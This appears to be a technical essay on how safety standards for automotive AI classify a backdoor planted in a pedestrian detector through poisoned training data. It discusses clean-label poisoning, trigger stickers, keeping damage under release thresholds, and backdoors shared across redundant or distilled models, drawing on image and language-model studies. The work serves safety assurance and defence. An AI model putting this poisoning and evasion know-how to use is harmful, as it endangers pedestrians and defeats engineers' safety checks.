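Even if the missed pedestrian fits the definition, the usual measures against systematic failures may not work on a backdoor. IEC 61508 requires software to have a "systematic capability", which Ladkin (2019) describes in *Cybersecurity for safety in IEC 61508-3* as the quality that makes software appropriate for a function with a given safety integrity level (SIL). Software for a SIL 3 function needs systematic capability 3 (SC 3), and Part 3 of the standard has more than 40 pages of requirements on how to develop, inspect and assess the software.

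Ladkin pointed out that those requirements took no explicit account of security vulnerabilities. If SC 3 software has a vulnerability, the software may no longer be SC 3 once someone exploits it. Ladkin therefore proposed that assessors check whether software will maintain its capability as well as achieve it, and drafted about 15 pages of amendments. One of the first two people to comment said the proposal could be condensed, and the other said it was pointless and unnecessary.

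The amendment would help only partly with a backdoor. Ladkin's example concerns software that was graded correctly but might lose its grade later. The carmaker's detector contained the backdoor when the carmaker tested it, so any grade it received was wrong from the start. To grade it correctly, an assessor would have had to find the backdoor, or at least the gap in the supplier's process that let it in.

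Reviews and tests work against mistakes partly because mistakes do not change in response to them. If a supplier hires a second contractor to check labels, careless errors become rarer, but an attacker who learns of the check can switch to clean-label poisoning. An attacker who knows the accuracy needed for release can also keep the damage small enough for the model to pass.

An attacker can also target the component meant to detect faults. Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, planted backdoors in models that detect and locate faults in systems such as electricity grids. Their attack succeeded with 10% of the training data poisoned, a thousand times the share in the running example, so a supplier would be more likely to notice the poisoning. But if a safety engineer relies on such a model as a safeguard, an attacker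 can turn it off.

These are good reasons to doubt the controls but weaker reasons to reject the classification, since ordinary reviews and tests also miss many honest mistakes, and the resulting failures are still systematic. The danger is that a safety team might classify the backdoor as a systematic fault, apply its usual process and consider the matter closed.

### Malicious logic as a development fault

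Avižienis and colleagues include sabotage in a general classification of faults based on eight criteria, including whether a fault arises in development or in use, whether it is in hardware or software, and whether the person who caused it meant harm. The criteria allow 256 combinations, of which they consider 31 likely. The group they call "malicious logic" includes faults that arise in development, such as logic bombs, Trojan horses and trapdoors.

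A backdoor fits this group closely because it arises during development, is inside the system, is in the software and is permanent. A careless programming error can share all of these properties and differ only in its author's objective. Avižienis and colleagues also count developers with malicious objectives and faulty development tools as part of the environment in which a system is built, so their scheme can include a bribed labeller or a trojaned pretrained model.

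The research community behind the taxonomy started with accidental faults and added intentional malicious ones in a 1992 book. In 2004, Avižienis and colleagues wrote that a restriction to nonmalicious faults "was addressing only a part of the problem".

They also distinguish the planted fault from the act that exploits it. A vulnerability is an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system, and security engineers call a malicious external fault an attack. If the attacker puts the sticker on the van, the faults inside and outside the detector are both malicious. If the van's owner puts it there because they like the design, only the fault inside the detector is malicious, but the pedestrian is in the same danger.

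Under the taxonomy, a fault can be both a deliberate attack and a development defect without contradiction, because the terms "malicious" and "development" describe the purpose behind a fault and the stage at which it was introduced. The taxonomy is not a safety standard, however, so a carmaker cannot show compliance by citing it.

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) classifies failures first by whether they are intentional. It lists 11 intentional failures, including poisoning and backdoors, and six unintentional ones, including incomplete testing. In one of its examples, researchers added malicious samples, at a rate of 8%, to the training data of a model that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin. This changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients.

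Sorting faults by intent has given Microsoft's machine-learning engineers a threat model to work through before deployment. A list of ordinary programming errors would not have prompted them to think about what an attacker might do. But a developer who finds a fault often does not know why it is there. If a safety team had to establish intent before classifying the wrong warfarin doses, it would have to wait for the result of a criminal investigation.

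### Ladkin, Ricque and Bloomfield

Safety engineers argued over this overlap on the System Safety mailing list in 2015. In March, the software engineer Martyn Thomas asked whether IEC 61508 covered insiders who sabotage a system. He thought the issue went beyond terminology, because a safety case looks very different if the chance of catastrophe depends mainly on how badly someone wants to cause one. Bertrand Ricque, a program manager at the defence company Sagem, replied in *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)* (2015) that the standard did not yet cover such sabotage. He suspected that people were keeping safety and security apart for legal and liability reasons. He described safety as a matter of probability and consequence, to which security adds an attacker.

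Ladkin (2015) responded to the three-dimensional picture in June, in a thread on IEC 61508 and cybersecurity. Ladkin argued that the properties of the system determine the consequences of an unwanted event "exactly the same way" whether it happens by chance or on purpose. For a deliberate event, an analyst can assume that it happens, instead of treating it as a matter of chance, and trace what follows through the causal graph. For the detector, the analyst assumes that the sticker is in view, however it got there, and traces the effects from the missing box to the missing brake command and the collision.

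Ricque accepted this for consequences but not for causes, because looking for deliberate causes means considering far more possibilities, some well outside the system's own functions. Peter Bishop (2015), chief scientist at the safety consultancy Adelard, added that the causes in a conventional safety analysis are fairly stable, whereas people keep inventing new attacks.

Both sides are right about part of the problem. The IEC definition concerns how a failure follows from its cause, so Ladkin's argument applies directly to a backdoor. Ricque's objection applies earlier, when engineers list the causes they need to guard against. They can reasonably list the ways labellers go wrong, such as fatigue or a badly written instruction, but the possible triggers for a backdoor include every object that could appear in a street, and an attacker needs only one.

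Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, take a position between the two. They argue that security leaves the hazards unchanged but can change engineers' estimates of how likely a hazard is to lead to an accident. They start from an outline safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, and work out how each claim changes when attackers are considered, rather than proposing a separate security argument.

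Bloomfield and colleagues' outline, for a device such as a medical infusion pump, includes the claims that the device the evaluators examined is sound and that the supply chain delivers an equivalent device. They call the second claim particularly significant for security, since someone could tamper with the product on its way to the customer. In the running example, the second claim is true, because every car has exactly the detector that the carmaker tested. The first is false, because that detector already contained the backdoor when it was tested. A check that the delivered file matches the approved one would pass, since both files contain the backdoor.

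Bloomfield and colleagues cover this possibility under their claim about vulnerabilities, which includes threats from the whole life cycle, such as a development tool that inserts malicious code or has been made to omit a finding. A safety team using their method would therefore have to ask whether its evidence was trustworthy as well as favourable. However, the method does not include a way to find the 100 images.

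### Four hard cases

Suppose a labeller is told to ignore pictures of people on vehicles. The labeller misunderstands and, in 100 images, also leaves the boxes off real people standing next to a van with a picture of a person on it. Now suppose someone paid the labeller to leave off the same boxes. If the supplier trains on either dataset with the same settings and the same random numbers, the weights will be identical, and so will every failure on the road. A definition that called only one of these failures systematic would have to depend on the labeller's motive, which no examination of the car could reveal.

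*AI Maintenance* (2023) describes both incorrect annotation and deliberate poisoning as sources of noise in training data. That is a reasonable account of what training does with the images, but the supplier should respond to them differently. If the labeller misunderstood the instructions, the supplier corrects them and looks for other images in which people stand near pictures of people. If the labeller was bribed, the supplier has to recheck everything the labeller worked on, and the carmaker has to assume that someone knows the trigger.

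A contractor who skips boxes to save money is an in-between case, acting deliberately but not wanting to hurt anyone. Avižienis and colleagues classify this as a deliberate nonmalicious fault, which often results from an economic trade-off.

The attacker's objective is harder to state in the case of Nightshade, a tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2024. Artists use it to alter their pictures, almost invisibly, so that image generators trained on them without permission learn wrong associations. The publisher of a pretrained model might collect such pictures from the web, and a supplier might then build a pedestrian detector on that model. Nightshade targets image generators, and it is unclear whether it would affect a detector. If it did make the detector miss people, the failure would be systematic under the IEC definition, whatever the artists had intended.

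Judging by intent gives a much less stable answer. The artists meant to spoil somebody's model, but not this one, and they did not mean to injure a pedestrian. They also did not break into any system. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) describes adversaries who plant backdoors by uploading poisoned images to sites such as Flickr, where developers later collect them. Siva Kumar and colleagues likewise note that a poisoner may need no special access. An artist who posts an altered picture on a personal website is using their own site, so a control that looks for unauthorised access would not detect the poisoning.

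A detector can also acquire something like a backdoor by accident. If the training images include many red-and-white road-works barriers and, by coincidence, no one is standing near any of them, the detector might learn that a barrier means no people, much as the system in the National Academies' example learned to rely on snow. It would then miss road workers beside barriers in every car that uses it. The failure meets both conditions of the IEC definition, although some engineers would call the underlying problem a functional insufficiency.

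No attacker is involved until somebody discovers the pattern and places a barrier in the road to make cars fail to detect pedestrians. That person is exploiting an accidental fault, just as most software intruders exploit flaws that programmers left by mistake. Security and safety teams therefore both have to deal with a fault whether or not somebody planted it.

In the last case, the supplier may train a model to give an odd answer to a secret trigger so that it can later prove that a competitor copied the model. This watermark works the same way as a backdoor. If the trigger appears by chance on a street and the detector misses a person, the failure has a deterministic cause in the weights that only a modification can remove.

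The supplier might say that the model behaved as designed. ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning behaviour, which includes unintended behaviour "with respect to the design intent", as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) quotes it. The supplier intended the odd answer to the secret input, but for emergency braking the intent that should count is the carmaker's, which was for the car to stop for people. A simple remedy is for the supplier to describe the watermark to the carmaker. If the watermark counts as a security measure against theft of the model, the clause on safety manuals in Part 3 of IEC 61508 would give the carmaker a reason to expect that description.

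### What follows from the label

The answer under this wording is the same in all four cases, so engineers can apply it when they first discover a fault and know little about its history. They can start work before anyone has established a motive, and they know that every car with the same weights needs the modification.

Engineers cannot accurately predict a rate for systematic failures. Because the backdoor is classed as systematic, a supplier cannot assign it a small failure rate, add that to the camera's rate and show that the total is within the target for the integrity level.

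Classifying a deliberately inserted fault as systematic may bring some security work into the safety process under ISO 26262. If only process or design measures can prevent a systematic fault, then controlling who can edit the training images is one such process measure. A safety team that accepts the classification has grounds to ask for evidence of that control, whichever department runs it.

But the IEC definition does not prevent a systematic failure from also being a security threat. The shared folder where the attacker altered the images is still a vulnerability, and the attacker may still be active. The definition also does not identify a test that would have found the backdoor before release. A safety team could classify the fault correctly, follow every requirement for systematic capability and still ship the car with the backdoor.

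## Malfunction, functional insufficiency or threat: how AI safety standards classify a backdoor

IEC 61508 classifies every failure of a safety-related system as either random or systematic, so a failure caused by a backdoor has to be systematic. Automotive engineers can treat the missed pedestrian as a malfunction under ISO 26262, a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448, or the result of a threat under ISO/SAE 21434. Each classification leads to different work and allows a different amount of risk to remain.

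### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, which is too narrow for systems that have to interpret street scenes. As ISO (2022) explains in the introduction to ISO 21448, such a system can behave dangerously even when it is "free from the faults addressed in the ISO 26262 series". For example, a pedestrian detector might miss people when the sun is low, even though its code is correct and its chip has no faults.

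ISO 21448 calls such shortcomings functional insufficiencies. According to *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), the standard divides them into performance insufficiencies and specification insufficiencies, and both lead to inadequate outputs. Poor detection in glare is a performance insufficiency. In an example of a specification insufficiency from UL Solutions, a certification company, an incomplete specification leaves one type of animal out of the training data, and the model later fails to detect that animal.

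Under ISO 21448, the animal's presence on the road is a triggering condition, a circumstance in use that turns an insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. The term is easily confused with a backdoor's trigger. In the running example, the trigger is the sticker, and the triggering condition is the whole scene in which a person stands beside the sticker and in the path of the car. Engineers usually look for triggering conditions among ordinary road hazards such as glare, heavy rain and stray animals, but an attacker can choose the trigger and carry it to a busy crossing.

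### The missed pedestrian under both standards

The argument for calling the backdoor an insufficiency is that engineers would find no coding error in the detector, training software that worked correctly, and a miss rate within its target. The car fails only in one circumstance, which is the pattern that ISO 21448 describes. That standard also applies to emergency intervention systems, according to ISO/PAS 8800, so it covers automatic emergency braking.

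But it is odd to call the backdoor a limit on performance, because the supplier's network would have learned to find people beside the sticker without the 100 altered images. "Specification insufficiency" fits better if the training data serve as the specification. Even then, a supplier who learns about the missing animal can repair the gap by adding photographs of it, but cannot add photographs of a sticker that nobody has noticed.

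The backdoor is arguably a malfunction because ISO 26262 includes design intent in its definition. Neither the carmaker nor the supplier intended the detector to ignore people beside a sticker, even if it met its measured target.

If intent is the only test, this argument makes every insufficiency a malfunction and leaves ISO 21448 with nothing to cover, since nobody intended the detector to miss people in low sun either. A better test is whether there is a fault, which ISO 26262 defines as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure. A hundred false labels are an abnormal condition, but the absence of some rare animal is not, because every training set has such gaps. By this test the backdoor is a malfunction, but so is the result of a labeller's honest mistakes, which many engineers would probably manage as a data insufficiency. The boundary was unclear before anyone applied it to backdoors.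 *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* found that existing work tends to mix faults and functional insufficiencies.

A backdoor is also hard to classify as a functional insufficiency because ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use. A safety engineer could therefore decline to analyse data poisoning under that standard. However, the exclusion fits the poisoning better than the failure it causes, since the van's owner may have put the sticker there innocently.

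### The chain of causes in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 keeps both categories for AI, building on ISO 26262 for malfunctioning behaviour and on ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. Clause 6.7, "Error concepts, fault models and causal models", covers both, with subclauses on the cause-and-effect chain, root cause classes and the classification of errors by their effect on safety. ISO's free preview includes these headings and the introduction, but not the text of the clause.

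*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes the same kind of causal chain. A limitation in the training data or the model's architecture causes an insufficiency in the trained model. A triggering condition in the input exposes the insufficiency, and the model produces an erroneous output. The error becomes a safety-related failure if later processing, such as a plausibility check, does not compensate for it.

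The running example fits every step, whether or not somebody altered the images on purpose. The 100 altered images cause an insufficiency in the weights, the scene beside the van exposes it, and the missing box leads to a failure because nothing downstream restores it.

Burton adapted the chain from Avižienis and colleagues, whose taxonomy includes malicious faults. But the causes Burton names are all non-malicious: lack of scalable oversight, insufficient knowledge of the operating environment, and a shift between training data and the data encountered in use. Burton considers attackers only under robustness, which can include sensitivity to adversarial examples. These are inputs that an attacker alters at the time of use to fool a model, and they can work on a model that has no backdoor.

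ISO's public text for ISO/PAS 8800 leaves open whether malicious causes belong in the chain. The scope covers risk from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" and does not mention attacks. The introduction lists related publications on AI safety, including ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/IEC TR 5469, but no security standard. Neither section excludes malicious causes or refers them to ISO/SAE 21434, so a root cause class for deliberate alteration would be compatible with both.

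In practice, engineers are likely to classify a backdoor as a functional insufficiency. Hawkins (2025) works through a traffic-sign detector for BSI in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*. Hawkins deals with errors from functional insufficiencies and assumes that somebody else handles random hardware failures and systematic faults "in the execution platform". A backdoor is in the model rather than the platform that runs it. Hawkins also refers to "classic systematic faults", as do the slides by Simkin (2021) on an early draft. "Classic" seems to mean the bugs of ordinary programmed software, which would not include a backdoor.

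Hawkins restates the requirement that verification must provide evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". This requirement applies to a backdoor however it is classified. A hidden rule about stickers is unintended functionality for the carmaker, whoever put it there, so the carmaker has grounds to ask the supplier for this evidence.

Hawkins's example also shows that a developer can follow the method while knowing little about a model's origins. The development starts from a network already trained for an autonomous truck. This is justified on the grounds that the two vehicles meet similar driving scenes, so reusing the weights speeds up learning without compromising the safety requirements. The similarity is a sensible reason to expect good performance, but it isn't evidence that the truck's network was free of backdoors.

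### Malicious inputs in ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

ISO/IEC TR 5469 addresses attacks more openly as part of functional safety. Clause 8 discusses the properties of AI systems and the related functional safety risks. The subclauses of Clause 8.5, "Resilience to adversarial and intentional malicious inputs", cover general mitigations and attacks on AI models. The report therefore covers malicious inputs alongside transparency, changing environments and hardware problems, rather than in a separate security document.

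Clause 10.3.5, "Protection of the data and parameters", comes under measures to make AI components more reliable. In the running example, the data are the million images and the parameters are the detector's weights, so the clause title covers both things an attacker might alter. ISO/IEC also has headings for fault models and for a failure analysis of offline training, the stage at which the 100 images compromised the detector.

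These titles come from ISO/IEC's free preview, which ends before the clauses. They don't show whether "inputs" in 8.5 includes training images or only what the camera sees in use. This matters because a sticker could fool a detector in two ways. It could be an adversarial example, which exploits a weakness that training left by accident, and a developer can look for such weaknesses by altering test images. It could also be a trigger, meaning that someone trained the network to respond to that particular design, and general robustness to altered images may not help.

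TR 5469 is also a technical report, so it provides information rather than requirements. In *The Interaction between “Artificial Intelligence” and “the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems”*, Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi (2025) describe it as preliminary. They expect its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to build on it and include concepts from ISO/PAS 8800.

That successor appears to be unpublished as of late 2026. It has three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples of application. The last recorded step for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* came on 11 April 2026, when the comment period on a committee draft closed. *Artificial intelligence*, an entry from the German standards body DIN, lists Part 1 as a project that began in February 2025.

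According to BSI, the proposed scope of Part 3, which contains the examples, includes "general considerations on how security threats can affect safety". DIN's summary of Part 1, which contains the requirements, does not mention security and says only that developers should use the document together with the applicable functional safety standards. The summary may be incomplete, and the drafts may change. If security ends up only in the examples, a supplier could meet every requirement without considering data poisoning.

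### What each label demands

Under ISO/SAE 21434, the training images and the weights would both be assets, since an asset can be data as well as a component. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) describes the next steps, in which engineers rate the impact of each threat as severe, major, moderate or negligible and trace the paths by which an attacker could carry it out. The standard also recommends a cybersecurity case, an argument that the component is secure, backed by documents from the development work. The standard does not prescribe particular technical methods.

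| Label | Main analysis | Main evidence | Risk that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction from a systematic fault (ISO 26262) | Hazards, and the faults that could lead to them | Records of specification, review and testing, with rigour set by the integrity level | No failure rate to set against the fault; engineers rely on the required measures |
| Functional insufficiency (ISO 21448) | Insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them | Test results from representative and difficult scenes | Whatever a quantitative acceptance criterion allows |
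| Threat (ISO/SAE 21434) | Threat scenarios and attack paths | The cybersecurity case | Whatever the combined rating of feasibility and impact allows |

The last column makes the most difference for a backdoor. Burton writes the acceptance criterion of ISO 21448 as a weighted share of inputs. Let $P(i)$ be the probability of input $i$ in normal use. Let $A(i)$ mean that the input is within the conditions the system was designed for, and $G(i)$ that the output is good enough. In slightly simplified notation, the system is acceptably safe if

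$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,A(i)\wedge G(i)} P(i)}{\sum_{i:\,A(i)} P(i)} \ge AC$$

where $AC$ is the lowest acceptable share. In Hawkins's example, the component must correctly detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames. Suppose that the pedestrian detector has the same target and that a clean version would find people in 97% of frames. If the backdoored version misses everyone beside the sticker and the sticker is present in a share $q$ of the frames, the detector still passes as long as $0.97(1-q) \ge 0.95$. That allows $q$ to be about 2%, so the sticker could be in one frame in fifty. A trigger that an attacker wanted to keep secret would be far rarer.

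Burton's framework allows stricter conditions, such as a limit on successive errors or an even spread of errors across classes of input. A limit on successive errors suits a backdoor better, because the detector misses the person in frame after frame. But the criterion still weights each violation by how often the scene occurs, and engineers can check the spread of errors across only the classes they have thought of. Burton also concedes that nobody can characterise $P$ perfectly for a system as complex as automated driving.

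Regulators and standards committees seem to be moving towards more targets of this kind. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026) reports on a new international project led jointly by China and the US. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, told the outlet that automated driving may have at most one failure per 10,000 operating hours, and that engineers must divide this figure among the AI subsystems. If a car encountered the sticker beside a person in its path once in 100,000 hours, the backdoor would account for only a tenth of the permitted failures.

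*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises such targets on different grounds. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component, but the paper argues that existing standards do not achieve this for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. Even a perfect breakdown would not change the calculation above.

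Classifying a backdoor as a security threat allows a different kind of leniency. HORIBA MIRA (2025), an automotive engineering company, describes a proposed "targeted attack feasibility", the level of feasibility an attack is allowed to have after the developers have applied their controls. The proposal is in a draft companion to ISO/SAE 21434, probably as part of an informative annex. In the running example, a security engineer might reasonably rate the whole attack as difficult because the attacker has to tamper with the contractor's images unnoticed. Once that has happened, the attacker only needs to put up a sticker. The original rating then badly understates the danger, and nobody will know to revise it.

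### Between the labels

Three careful engineers, each following a reasonable reading of a different standard, could therefore all approve the carmaker's detector even though it contains a backdoor. The first checks the software for classic systematic faults and finds none. The second compares the miss rate with the target and finds it acceptable. The third, a security engineer, concludes that an attack on the training images is unlikely enough to tolerate.

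The professional literature tends to keep safety and security work separate. Wooderson and colleagues, who include a head of functional safety and a chief cybersecurity engineer, treat data poisoning and backdoors as security risks and ISO/PAS 8800 as a safety standard, though they acknowledge that attacks on lane detection endanger passengers. But a carmaker who handed the problem to the security team at that time would have found little specific guidance, because the AI security standards the article mentions, including ISO/IEC 27090, were at an early stage.

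The available labels also depend on the product. Wooderson and colleagues list training data poisoning as a possible attack on models that predict a battery's health. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates a battery's charge, because the system has no complex sensors. An attacker could plant similar backdoors in that model and in the pedestrian detector, but only the detector's developers would consider ISO 21448.

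Malfunction is the best of the three terms for the altered weights, because the false training labels are an abnormal condition and the resulting behaviour contradicts what the carmaker intended. Classifying a backdoor this way also prevents anyone from excusing it, once known, because its trigger is rare. Engineers can still use Burton's chain to trace the effects and a threat analysis to identify who could have altered the data. For this, they have to add deliberate alteration to the list of root causes themselves, since the published scope of ISO/PAS 8800 contains no instruction to do so.

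## What an adversary does to assumptions of chance and independence

Engineers who treat a backdoor as a malfunction will put it through a safety analysis. In that analysis, they assume that dangerous situations arise by chance, at a rate they can estimate from experience, and that separate safeguards seldom fail together. Someone who plants a backdoor can undermine both assumptions.

### Exposure when somebody chooses the moment

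ISO 26262 grades each hazardous event by severity, controllability and exposure. ISO (2018) defines controllability as the ability of the people involved, including people near the vehicle, to avoid harm by reacting in time. *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (2014) describes exposure as being in a situation that could be hazardous if it coincided with the failure under analysis. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, says engineers can rate exposure by how long a situation lasts or by how often it arises. Frequency suits faults such as an airbag that will not fire, which stay hidden until a particular event, and a backdoor is also a fault of this kind.

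Exposure runs from E0 ("almost never") to E4 ("very frequently"). *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* describes how the three grades add up to an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management (QM).

In a self-driving car with nobody ready to brake, failing to stop for a pedestrian might rate S3 for severity, C3 for controllability and E4 for exposure, which makes it ASIL D. If a tester notices that the detector misses people beside one odd sticker and, not suspecting an attack, rates that scene alone, the rating falls to ASIL A at E1 and to QM at E0.

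That rating would be reasonable if the sticker appeared only by chance, at the earlier figure of one such encounter in 100,000 hours of driving. But an attacker could put the sticker on a post at a busy crossing where ten cars an hour have to brake for someone. One hour there would produce as many encounters as chance does in a million hours of driving. The attacker could also wait until most of the fleet is on the road and put up stickers in fifty cities on the same morning. BSI's *Technical Guide* (2025) warns that attackers may stay hidden and strike later for maximum damage, and that statistics on past component failures do not generally describe what an adversary does.

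Ladkin gives a similar example in *The Notion of Security Risk*. A device that cuts the power when current leaks malfunctions about once a year, and engineers accept the risk on that basis. An intruder then reprograms the device through a smart meter. Staff reset or replace it, but the intruder returns the next day. The hazard now occurs daily, so the engineers' basis for accepting the risk no longer holds.

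Ladkin argues that engineers should not assign a probability to such an attack, because it depends on someone's motives and skill. He instead ranks a vulnerability by how many barriers to exploiting it remain. At level 1 nobody knows of the vulnerability, and at level 5 someone has installed the means to exploit it. A detector that has accidentally learned to ignore people beside road-works barriers starts at level 1, while a planted backdoor is already at level 5 when the car goes on sale. The scheme is weak here because the carmaker knows about neither fault and so cannot tell which level applies.

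Security engineers already rate attacks without estimating how often they happen. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) describes one method, used with ISO/SAE 21434, that adds up ratings for the time, expertise, knowledge, window of opportunity and equipment an attack requires. When several attack paths lead to the same threat, the standard's example uses the rating of the most feasible one. This suits a backdoor better than averaging over ordinary driving does, because an attacker needs only one easy path.

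The chance rate is still useful as a lower bound on exposure, but not as an upper bound. It is safer to rate exposure for the broad situation of people being in the path of cars, and to analyse any known trigger as if it were present. According to the 2014 paper on exposure, the standard's tables can give values that are too high, but when an attacker is involved, it is a worse mistake to lower those values than to leave them too high.

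### Two detectors with one backdoor

A carmaker might respond by fitting a second detector and braking if either one reports a person. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and that their misses are independent. Both would then miss the same person once in 1,000,000 encounters.

Now suppose that both contain the same backdoor, which always works, and that the trigger is present in a share $q$ of encounters. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the ordinary miss rates, the joint miss rate is

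$$P = q + (1-q)\,p_1 p_2$$

If $q$ is 1 in 10,000, $P$ is about 101 in 1,000,000, roughly a hundred times what the carmaker calculated. Each detector's miss rate rises only from 1.0 to 1.1 per thousand, an increase that someone testing either detector alone could easily overlook.

| Arrangement | Trigger in 1 encounter in 10,000 | Attacker always supplies the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Two detectors, no backdoor | 1 miss in 1,000,000 | 1 miss in 1,000,000 |
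| Two detectors, backdoor in one | 1.1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two detectors, same backdoor in both | 101 in 1,000,000 | Every time |
| Three detectors, same backdoor in all | 100 in 1,000,000 | Every time |

A third detector that shares the backdoor therefore adds almost nothing, whereas a second one without it keeps most of the benefit of redundancy.

The first row is optimistic even without an attacker, since a person in dark clothes at night is hard to detect with any camera. The third row may be too pessimistic, because real backdoors do not always work. If each detector independently missed the person in only 14% of encounters with the trigger, the joint rate would be about 3 in 1,000,000. How much the carmaker loses therefore depends on how reliably one backdoor works in both models.

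### Dependent failures in ISO 26262

Failures are dependent when the probability that they occur together is not the product of their separate probabilities, as Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* explains. Part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) has a clause on analysing such failures and an annex with a framework for identifying them. Engineers use the analysis to look for any single event or cause that could defeat a required independence.

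ISO distinguishes two kinds of dependent failure. In a cascading failure, one element's failure causes another's. In a common cause failure, a single event or root cause directly makes two or more elements fail, and it can lie outside all of them. The 100 altered images are such a root cause if both detectors learn from them.

When the elements also fail in the same way, ISO calls it a common mode failure. Its example is a system that compares two temperature sensors and shuts down if they differ by 5 °C or more. If both drift together, the difference stays small and the system keeps running. Similarly, two detectors with the same backdoor both report an empty road, so comparing their outputs shows no difference.

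Independence also affects how much work the safety team has to do. Part 9 lets engineers split one safety requirement into redundant requirements on separate elements, each at a lower integrity level, so that an ASIL D requirement can become two at ASIL B. ISO calls this ASIL decomposition and requires "sufficient independence" between the elements. According to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), redundant requirements on elements that are not independent enough keep the original level. A carmaker who splits the requirement between two detectors trained on the same poisoned images would apply less rigour to each, even though the detectors are not independent.

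ISO's definition of a common cause does not mention intent, so the safety team can include data poisoning in its common-cause analysis without deciding whether it is a security matter. But the team has to trace what went into each detector back beyond its supplier, because two unconnected companies may have downloaded the same file.

### What diverse models have in common

Two detectors with different network designs, from different suppliers, may still share:

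- **Training images**, especially from public datasets.
- **A pretrained model**, whose backdoor both suppliers inherit.
- **A labelling contractor**, whose dishonest employee can leave boxes off in both suppliers' images.
- **Training and deployment tools**, which an attacker could use to alter both models.
- **A larger model that supplies the labels**, if both suppliers train on its outputs.

The last item relies on distillation, in which a smaller student model learns from a teacher model. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that backdoors in language models can survive this process, even on datasets that the attacker had not anticipated when choosing the trigger. The fault enters through the teacher's answers, so inspecting the data that the supplier collected would reveal no tampered examples.

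*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, argues for taking a majority vote among models from different sources. A model has a backdoor only if an attacker has tampered with it, and even if all the models have backdoors, they are unlikely to respond to the same trigger. This argument is good when several attackers work separately, but it fails if the sources all depend on one compromised supplier further up the chain.

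*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) also proposes voting, and suggests diversifying models by architecture, subset of the data or random starting weights. Changing only the starting weights would do little against poisoned data. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, set a stricter requirement of three or more components, each with a different model, different training data and a different development team. Even then, poisoned labels could reach every component if the teams hire the same labelling contractor.

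### Whether one backdoor works in several models

If an attacker poisons enough data, changing the network's architecture offers little protection. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (2022) trained five types of image classifier on data poisoned in the same way. The attack succeeded more than 96% of the time on every dataset against vision transformers, a newer design than the convolutional networks in the comparison. *SoK* (2023), a comparison of backdoor triggers, found that VGG was usually the most vulnerable of the older architectures and AlexNet the least. But two others became about as vulnerable as VGG as the share of poisoned data rose.

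Results with very little poison are more encouraging for the carmaker. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) tested clean-label backdoors with 100 poisoned images, about 0.008% of a large dataset and close to the share in the running example. The better of two attacks succeeded 14% of the time and the other 3.5%. With 50 poisoned images in a smaller dataset, the better attack's success rate averaged 19.37% across three architectures. The tests used image classifiers rather than detectors, and an attacker who can also falsify labels has an easier task.

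Attackers can also prepare for diversity. *Sleeper Agent* (2021), which is unrelated to the later language-model study of almost the same name, tested a clean-label attack on image classifiers. It designed the poison against several architectures at once, and the poison was extremely effective on a range of models, provided the victim's architecture was among those used to design it. For language models, *Pick Your Poison* (2026) selected sets of poisoned examples using one model and tried them on nine others. Many of the sets beat randomly chosen ones at making the new models refuse requests or comply with them, but results for a third behaviour, involving commands, were more mixed.

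A shared pretrained model is probably the greater danger. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) planted backdoors in a pretrained image network and then fine-tuned it several times with different random seeds. Most triggers still worked nearly 100% of the time. The wrong answer a trigger produced changed with the seed, so two suppliers' models might fail in different ways, and comparing their outputs could reveal the fault. But if the only possible answers are "person" and "no person", two models that fail are likely to give the same answer.

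How well a backdoor transfers between two models can also depend on the direction. *BAPLe++* (2026) studied backdoors hidden in learned prompts, small add-ons that adapt a medical image model to a task. Backdoors made for one radiology model remained almost fully effective on a second, but those made for the second weakened considerably on the first. A carmaker who tested transfer in only one direction could therefore be wrong about the other.

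Merging the weights of several models into one network can weaken a backdoor. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) reports that averaging the weights gives reasonable protection when several related models are available and less when there are few. Exchanging whole modules between the models worked better, even when some of them shared a backdoor. A carmaker could not easily do this with detectors from competing suppliers, because their networks have different structures.

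### Cameras and lasers in one network

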